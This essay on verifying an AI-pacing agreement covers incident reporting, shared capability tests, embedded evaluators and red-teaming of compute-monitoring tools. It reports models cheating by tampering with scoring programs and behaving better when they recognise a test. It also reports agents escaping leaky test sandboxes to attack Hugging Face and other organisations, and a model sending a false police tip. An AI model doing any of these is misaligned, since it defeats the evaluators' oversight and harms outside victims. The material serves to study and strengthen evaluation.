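Incident reports are a good way to learn about disobedient agents, but they don't cover automated research that goes to plan. A pacing rule would therefore need routine reports too, and the revised FRONTIER Act may be a first step towards them.

Deadlines are another weakness. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery, like the one in Moran's bill, doesn't cover the two months before anybody noticed, and it may favour companies that don't look hard for problems.

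### Science, secrets and surveillance

Many of these powers would be alarming in any other field. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secured offices without personal phones, and sting operations. These measures might affect only tens of thousands of people, but intelligence agencies looking for unknown projects would have to search among many more.

Restricting research would also harm science. American law already keeps nuclear weapon designs secret by default and lets the government block publication of some patent applications. AI research is much more open, and a method that improves a chatbot might also improve software that reads X-rays. Scher admits that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. If researchers can't tell what is banned and face prison for getting it wrong, they will probably avoid a good deal of legal work.

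Companies have their own reasons to object. A reviewer who sees B's research code sees its most valuable secrets, and could remember a good idea without copying any code. People who might sue or prosecute B could also learn from an honest incident report what its engineers knew and when, which Hoefer thinks could discourage candour. Lawmakers could limit how courts use such reports, but if they went too far, a company could protect itself from claims by people its mistakes had harmed simply by reporting those mistakes.

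The most serious danger is deliberate abuse. Scher warns that governments could use badly safeguarded mechanisms for political repression, suppressing legitimate research, or spying on people. For example, a government could accuse a critic of secret AI research, seize her computers and read her messages. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power in a few hands.

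One reply is to keep the scope narrow. Baker and colleagues would check only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt universities and small companies. This limit suits rules on frontier training, but half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight chips. A limit high enough to protect ordinary scientists would also exempt much of the research that a ban is meant to stop.

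Automated screening could make these checks somewhat less intrusive. A classifier would scan the code or the agents' work, and a person would see only what it flagged. But employees give the agents their instructions, so a system that monitors the agents also monitors the staff. Someone also has to choose what the classifier flags, and a government could quietly add political topics.

Legal safeguards address this more directly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders restricting a frontier model. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), Congress would receive a copy of every order, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, then go to court. Similar safeguards could apply to searches and interviews, but they work only where courts are independent, and an international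 agreement would also have to cover countries where courts are not independent.

Whistleblowers also need legal protection, which the bill's sponsors neglected. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Supporters of layered checks hope that several moderate measures can replace one extreme one. A company might accept whistleblower meetings, code review and occasional interviews more readily than permanent surveillance of every employee. But each layer gives somebody another power to misuse, and most layers cover only organisations that have declared themselves, which leaves little besides informers and spies to detect a small secret team with its own chips.

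Someone also has to act on what the checks reveal. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She also co-wrote a paper warning that companies may capture their auditors, and that the rules may protect large companies from smaller rivals.

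Governments could introduce whistleblower channels and routine disclosure soon, and both would be useful even without an agreement to slow AI development. The case for lie detectors, stings and the review of scientific papers is much weaker, at least until someone can define banned research clearly enough for an honest scientist to avoid it.

Inspectors can also learn something about research by testing the models it produces, without watching the researchers. If B's new model is much better than its declared compute and known methods can explain, B may have found a better algorithm. Scher would treat such a gap only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it, and some models now behave differently when they recognise a test.

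## Building shared tests of AI models

Suppose A and B agree that only tested models may run, but let each company choose its own test. A gives its model good software tools and a week to attempt something dangerous, while B gives its model ten minutes. B's model passes, and a rerun in the checking room would confirm that the result was genuine.

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds above which a model needs extra caution. Each company sets its own threshold, and there is no common benchmark.

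B would also have good reason to reject a test that A wrote alone. A model fails this kind of test by doing the dangerous task well, so A could choose tasks that B's models are good at. The two companies therefore have to agree on the test before either knows the results.

### From a worry to a pass mark

Suppose they want extra monitoring for any model that can do a week of AI research by itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies that test AI, has published a guide for outside evaluators that covers many of the choices A and B would face. Applied to their rule, the work looks like this:

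1. They define what they want to measure. "AI research" is too vague. They might choose the ability to make a training program run faster without human help, and state that this leaves out deciding what to study.
2. They collect varied tasks and have skilled people try them first, so that a score means something. The tasks have to stay secret. A model that saw them in training may score too high, and B could also train its model to fail them on purpose.
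3. They fix the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of compute that the model gets.
4. They agree on how to mark the answers. If an AI system does the marking, people mark a sample as well, to see whether they agree with it.
5. They set a pass mark.
6. Several laboratories run the test on the same model and compare their results.

Test results depend heavily on the effort put into testing, such as the number of attempts a model gets. A model that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt could therefore honestly report that the model can't do the task, while a laboratory that allows ten could report that it usually can.

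Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance "capability elicitation". The network advises them to mark every model's answers in the same way, but not necessarily to use the same prompts, because a prompt that works badly on one model shows little about what that model could do. B has no incentive to look for the best prompt for its own model, so A would want somebody else to do the elicitation, or at least want the test to require a minimum amount of effort.

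The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the companies want to catch any model that can solve half of all such tasks. If B's model solves 45 out of 100, its true rate could be between about 35% and 55%. To be fairly sure that a model's true rate is below 50%, they would have to stop any model that solves more than about 40.

The network's guide leaves out several kinds of test that a pacing rule would need, including tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to break its safeguards. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so A and B would have to work out the pass mark themselves.

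### Three joint exercises

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it.

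In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They documented what they did so they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in another language, which testing only in English would miss. The members also compared AI graders with human graders.

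The same three countries led the third exercise, which the network published in July 2025. It tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test consistently across sites because the results depend on the tools and simulated computers around the model as well as the model itself.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, reported findings from the first exercise about methods and process, not about the model's scores. That was a sensible start, but A and B would also need to know how much scores from two honest laboratories usually differ. If they often differ by 8 points on the same model, a score of 38 in B's laboratory and 46 in A's is no evidence of cheating, even if only one is above a pass mark of 40.

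These exercises also took place between governments with little reason to deceive one another. A treaty on frontier models would need both China and the United States, but China is not a member, and the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not mention the United States.

In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a bilateral partnership on AI security that dates from 2024. The text, as published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, sets three priorities: compatible security standards, more information sharing, and technical cooperation. The technical cooperation includes regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is well short of a promise to carry them out. They will share some sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance,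 so much of what they learn may never reach a wider group.

### Who lets the testers in

The companies whose models matter most here are not based in Britain or Canada. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with the developers, but events in September 2026 showed that such access can be fragile. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model Mythos 5.1.

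On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

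Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The British government then promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. More money can pay for staff and computers, but the institute would still depend on foreign governments to let companies hand over their models. If Washington could keep its closest ally's testers out for several weeks, a rule that relied on shared tests would need guaranteed access and an agreed consequence for any government that withdrew it.

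### Scores that depend on the scorer

Even with full access, testers struggle to measure the newest models. METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. Its estimates range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task, for example by interfering with the scoring program.

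Scoring can matter a great deal. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30.

| How evaluators treat cheating | Success rate | Can it do 40-hour tasks half the time? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | No |
| As if the attempt never happened | 40 of 70, or 57% | Yes |
| As success | 70 of 100, or 70% | Yes |

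Each method has some merit. A model that cheated has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to do it without cheating. Skill at cheating is also worrying in itself.

The choice could determine whether a rule applies to a model. If A and B required extra monitoring above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the limit on the lowest estimate and at nearly seven times the limit on the highest. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

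METR also has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. If a model solves seven out of ten long tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. More tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive. Timing three skilled people on each of 50 month-long (160-hour) tasks would take 24,000 hours of paid work, or about 12 years of one person's time. This is another reason to share the cost and start early.

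### Models that recognise a test

A test can also understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model disobeys instructions 5% of the time when it doesn't detect a test, but recognises 80% of test situations and always obeys in those. It will then disobey in only 0.2 × 5% = 1% of test cases. If the limit is 2%, the model passes, although it is well over the limit in ordinary use. Repeating the test at ten laboratories wouldn't help, since all ten would get the same misleading result.

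Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This problem is especially serious for Apollo because it tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

More realistic tests help, but models are also getting better at detecting these. Evaluators can instead look at what a model did in real work, or examine its internal activity for signs that it has detected the test. Both require much more access than being able to send questions to a finished model.

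### Agents that got out of the test

Realistic tests can also be dangerous, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

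Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. The test environments should have been sealed, but mistakes in the setup had left them connected to the internet.

So the models had a reason to look for shortcuts, and the barriers around them were weaker than the testers believed. Detection was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, and OpenAI established four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. In another case, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health website. That hack took months to detect and disclose, according to a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

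Governments have also responded. California is suing OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its attorney general counts the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 showing a "loss of control". The British government plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. President Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

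The incidents suggest that the last step in building a shared test, repeating it across laboratories, could be dangerous. Each laboratory has to contain the agents, so the safety of the whole scheme may depend on the least careful one. If ten laboratories each ran 20 dangerous tests a year, and each test had a 1% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

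In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for containment standards and a registry of incidents. The standards could become part of the test, so that a result would count only if the laboratory had met them. A registry would let laboratories learn from each other's mistakes, provided that companies reported honestly.

Testers also have to protect themselves from outsiders. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and in a later incident that year, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A laboratory that held secret test questions and unreleased models from several rivals would be a much more attractive target.

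### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release, after the developer had finished training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. By the time outside evaluators get a model, the company may already be using it for serious work internally. The danger also depends on things that a test of the model can't measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its agents.

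*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's essay of 12 September, proposed a three-step remedy. Outside evaluators would first work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Companies would then coordinate with each other, and countries would do so after them. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made only the broader promise of independent evaluation in the White House accord.

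On 15 October, Anthropic announced that the evaluator METR had started work there. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without permission.

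OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots for four organisations:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anybody would notice if they did.
- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also intends it to test the company's monitoring systems.
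- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it harder for the team to hear from employees who fear for their jobs. OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked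 on safety, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily and the partners are credible, which seems right. He also seems right to conclude that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge.

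### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard. It is funded by donations, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

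Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks its pilot looks much like contract work.

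Both AI companies choose their own evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators will examine. Neither has to renew an agreement with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and evaluators know this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that an evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

The companies and evaluators have argued most about publication. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its talks, and OpenAI says it was not seeking the right to approve full reports.

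The terms have since improved. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

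A separate METR project shows how much redactions can matter. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the speedup.

METR also disagreed with the company in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, which outsiders could not have learned from published figures.

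According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about.

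This dilemma will recur with any test of automated AI research, because the best evidence that a company has found a faster method may be the method itself. McCandlish also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluations, so METR's first report under the new terms will be a better guide to how much those terms allow.

The most useful evaluator for A and B would work inside both companies and apply the same test in each. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could begin to do this. But to protect their secrets, the laboratories have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might be reasonable for individuals, but barring whole organisations would prevent the comparison that a shared rule needs. An American nonprofit would still do little to reassure the Chinese government, and the US government has no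 evaluator inside a Chinese laboratory.

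## Testing the tools with red teams and rival states

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on substitutions they chose themselves, whereas Company B would choose its own after studying the method for as long as it liked. A tool's designers can test it only against tricks they have thought of, and B would need only one they missed to evade detection.

Suppose a tool always detects nine ways of cheating and never detects a tenth. Designers who tried all ten equally often would report a detection rate of 90%. B would use the tenth way every time, so A's chance of catching B would be zero.

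People with a reason to defeat a tool should attack it before anybody relies on it. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected computing environment, after it went on sale. If a state discovered a flaw like that in the third year of an agreement, it would have to wonder whether its rival had been exploiting the flaw since the first year.

### How to run a fair trial

Testers can start by looking for flaws in a design on paper. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes a system of network taps and asks readers to find its weak points before it is ready for a laboratory. This kind of review costs almost nothing, but it won't reveal a loose cable or a firmware mistake, so testers eventually have to attack real equipment while it runs real workloads.

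Say A and B want to know whether a tool can establish that a group of chips ran only inference last month. A sound trial might go like this:

1. They fix the claim and decide what counts as success before anybody sees a result.
2. The operator does honest work for several weeks, including repairs and software updates, and they count the false alarms.
3. On days picked at random, somebody secretly runs forbidden work. The people reading the tool's output don't know which days these are.
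4. A red team that doesn't answer to the tool's builders tries to cheat undetected. It gets the complete design, because a rival state would probably obtain it anyway.
5. The builders fix what they can, and the red team tries again.
6. The organisers publish all the results, including the failures that nobody could fix.

Most of the ways B could cheat involve disguising one kind of work as another, falsifying reports from the chips and sensors, smuggling data past the taps, or doing the work where the tool doesn't monitor it. The red team should also try combinations, since a trick that fails by itself may work while the inspectors are busy with something else.

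A and B need to run many honest workloads. If 300 produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. To show that fewer than one honest workload in 100,000 sets off an alarm, they would need about 300,000 without one. A busy server can run that many with little human effort.

Attacks take more work, so there will be fewer of them. If the red team makes 20 similar attempts and the tool detects them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, since a tool with that rate would detect all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A also learns nothing about attacks that the team didn't think of. If A knew who failed, how much money they had and how long they tried, it could compare the red team with the people B could hire.

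### Lucid Computing's testbed

The startup Lucid Computing is setting up something close to such a trial. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, and the servers will keep doing real work during the tests.

The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. This prevents Lucid, as the builder, from steering the attackers away from weak spots, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. Before testing starts, the two agree on how they will publish the results, including negative ones. Amodo also describes the red team as government-funded. But Lucid's announcement doesn't name the institute, its country or the project's funder, so outsiders can't yet judge how skilled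 or independent the red team is.

The first tests cover three claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The chips are where the operator says they are | A secure controller that starts before the server does, checks its firmware and gives it an identity that auditors can match to a place |
| The chips did the declared work | Power and network readings, compared with a signed list of jobs |
| The chips loaded the declared model | Attestation from protected environments |

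Another device in the cluster compares all this evidence, applies the agreed rules and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can remove a receipt without detection. The red team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, leak data through hidden channels, overload the equipment and physically tamper with it.

Lucid's system keeps measurements of network traffic but never a full copy of it. Customers may find this easier to accept than Cankaya's design, which requires B to be able to reproduce its traffic months later. However, without a full copy, inspectors have less to rerun. Lucid plans to develop separate recomputation prototypes for the red team to attack.

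The project has four targets:

- Estimate from power use how much computation the chips did, with an error of at most 10%.
- Detect when somebody moves a GPU without permission.
- Detect network traffic above an agreed limit.
- Fix every serious vulnerability that the tests find.

This list includes no limit on false alarms, so a system could meet both detection targets by raising the alarm all the time.

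The 10% target also shows how much harder the problem gets as the number of chips grows. On 16 chips, 10% of the work is less than two chips' worth, but in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs it is 20,000 GPUs' worth. If each of those 20,000 did 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Random errors would partly cancel out over a month, but a meter that always read 10% too low would keep missing that much work, which would have to be detected from the other evidence.

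Lucid calls its system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. The hardest parts will be handling so many devices and making sure that workers have installed each one properly. The system also can't reveal anything about chips that the operator hasn't declared.

Lucid has not announced any results. Even a failure would be useful, because so little of this work has been done. Lucid cites a status report in which Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms for rechecking work, but rated physical audits, tap installation and the security of the checking computers as "not on track". Red-teaming of recomputation hadn't started.

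Other researchers can use a test site that Lucid Computing runs in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, access is free for qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings. The site has one cabinet so far and may not get GPUs, so it is mainly suitable for testing power meters, network equipment and physical security.

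A research institute's red team may fail to break a tool that an intelligence agency would break. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that early development should happen in public but that red-teaming needs people with experience of attacks by states. He wants Britain's AI Security Institute to start by reviewing existing pilots and giving feedback. More ambitiously, it could try to disguise training as inference. He also proposes a verification team at the institute that would draw on the expertise of the country's cyber defence agency. Milton runs Amodo and admits that his company would benefit, but he is right that a tool meant to restrain states needs to be tested by attackers as skilled as a state's own.

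### Project Vela

Amodo and Milton both take nuclear arms control as their model. In the late 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but they disagreed about whether anyone could detect a secret underground test. Such an explosion sends out seismic waves, much as an earthquake does, but seismology was then a small science with few standard instruments.

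In 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started Project Vela to improve detection of nuclear explosions. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Sierra used ground instruments to look for explosions high in the atmosphere or in space, and Vela Hotel looked for them from satellites. Vela Uniform paid for about 120 standard seismic stations around the world. Geologists also used the stations' records to help establish the theory of plate tectonics.

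ARPA also tested a way to cheat. Theorists had suggested that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton device (equivalent to 5,300 tons of TNT) in a salt dome in Mississippi. Two years later, it exploded a much smaller device in the cavity the first had left. The cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so negotiators could estimate how large a test someone might hide this way.

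The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The first Vela satellites went up a week after the treaty came into force. The governments roughly banned what they could check and postponed the rest, and A and B would probably have to do the same.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

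In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. During the 1980s, American officials said the Soviets had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists disagreed.

Part of the dispute was about rock. The hot rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore looked bigger from a distance if it took place in Kazakhstan. Seismic magnitude goes up by about 0.75 when an explosion is ten times as powerful, and the difference in rock added roughly 0.35. An analyst who ignored this would overestimate a Soviet test by a factor of

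10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 290-kiloton test. This kind of false alarm is especially harmful because it would recur with every test and look like a pattern of cheating.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Each side measured the shock wave close to the bomb. The American method used a cable running down a hole near the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists estimated the explosion's power from how fast the intact part shortened. Both countries also recorded the seismic waves at distant stations, so they could compare the distant estimates with the close ones.

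In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and for a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and both treaties came into force that December. Each side could now measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors if it was above 35. The experiment had given both governments practice with the procedures they wrote into the rules, though the Cold War was ending, which also helped.

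Some of these rules dealt with the same problem as Cankaya's repeaters and one-way links. A cable so close to a bomb might pick up signals that revealed the bomb's design, so the hosts could install a device that blocked all signals unrelated to the yield. The visitors also had to bring identical sets of equipment so the hosts could keep one to examine.

### Britain's mock inspections

Milton writes that Britain, acting alone, held a series of mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. At the time, diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections.

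The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has "managed access" rules. Hosts may, for example, remove papers, cover sensitive equipment, and ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. A government that has played both host and inspector in a rehearsal can find out which precautions it needs before a real inspector arrives.

An AI company could hold a rehearsal like this without a treaty or a rival's participation. One group of employees would play the foreign inspectors and try to learn as many secrets as possible, while another group would try to prove compliance without revealing anything else. If the mock inspectors worked out the company's training method, the company would discover the weakness without exposing the method to a rival.

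### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Joint work on AI governance tools has to come much earlier than it did for monitoring nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so ARPA could monitor Soviet tests for decades before any American visited the Semipalatinsk test site, and joint work came last. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad, so most of the AI tools need the host country's consent from the first day.

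Nuclear inspectors also had less activity to sort through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that computing power has many more legitimate uses than the material for nuclear weapons. Explosions at test sites are occasional, while a data centre handles millions of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

Once scientists had compared the two test sites, they could use the comparison for years because the rock didn't change. But a red team's result applies to a particular version of the chips, firmware and monitoring software, and the next update may remove a weakness or add one. Organisers should therefore automate as much of the trial as possible and repeat it after every important change.

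Companies also own most of the sites, whereas the American and Soviet governments controlled their test sites and could invite whomever they liked. A government that wants Chinese engineers to attack equipment in an American company's data centre has to persuade the company or pass a law. The company would worry about its secrets and interruptions to its service, so the first hosts will more likely be research clusters and state-owned machines. Milton suggests Isambard, a British national supercomputer, and data centres in the areas that Britain has set aside for AI.

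AI tools are in one respect much easier to test than tools for detecting nuclear explosions. A red team with a rack of chips can break the rule hundreds of times a week without hurting anybody, as long as it runs harmless models. Nobody could have asked the Soviet Union to explode an illegal 300-kiloton bomb to check whether the Americans would notice. This partly makes up for the frequent updates.

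### What rivals can safely research together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what could go wrong when rivals do AI safety research together. They name four risks:

- The research could advance dangerous capabilities for everybody.
- It could help one side catch up with the other.
- It could expose secrets.
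- It could give somebody an opening to do harm, for example by planting a back door in software that both sides use.

Sharing safety research can be risky. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as safer. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon draw on knowledge that governments keep secret.

The paper compares four areas of research and finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Applying the four risks to a network tap shows why. A tap that fingerprints traffic doesn't make any model more capable, so it hardly helps a rival catch up. Engineers can develop it with openly available models and invented customer requests, so neither side has to share any secrets. A partner might plant a flaw, but each side can build its own copy from a public design and check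 the other's copy.

Shared protocols, such as an agreed way to run a test or report an accident, are mostly written procedures that both sides can read in full before adopting them. Joint work on secure AI chips looks riskier because it could teach a rival how to make better chips.

Bucknall and colleagues show that rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have identified the best areas for cooperation, and they did not study the benefits of each.

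The Open Skies Treaty went further by letting members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with agreed sensors. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. This resembles the arrangement that A and B need for recording devices. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, which shows that such an arrangement can break down.

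### Whether joint work teaches the other side to cheat

A government might object that a joint red team would teach countries how to cheat. If Chinese and American engineers spend a year attacking a network tap together, both countries will learn which attacks work. Either might use those attacks to evade the agreement or to break into other computers. A firmware flaw in a common chip, for example, could help a country deceive inspectors and also let an attacker into a hospital's computers.

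One reply is that secrecy would not protect the tool for long. Cankaya warns that a state with the equipment in its own data centres can build a copy and practise on it in private. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. Inspectors can likewise publish their verification method and hide only their random choices until B has committed to its records.

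In a joint trial, both sides also learn about the same flaws, and they can refuse to sign until the builders have fixed them. Until then, the red team could publish only the kind of attack that succeeded, without the details.

This reply doesn't address attacks that one side keeps secret. If Chinese engineers already knew how to defeat the tap and said nothing during the trial, the United States would trust a broken tool more. American engineers could do the same to China. Each government therefore needs its own private red team and should treat a successful joint trial as a minimum requirement. Several independent layers of checking would also help.

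The objection is a good reason to be careful with the details of attacks, but a weak reason to build the tools separately, because each side would then have to rely on equipment it had never been allowed to attack.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

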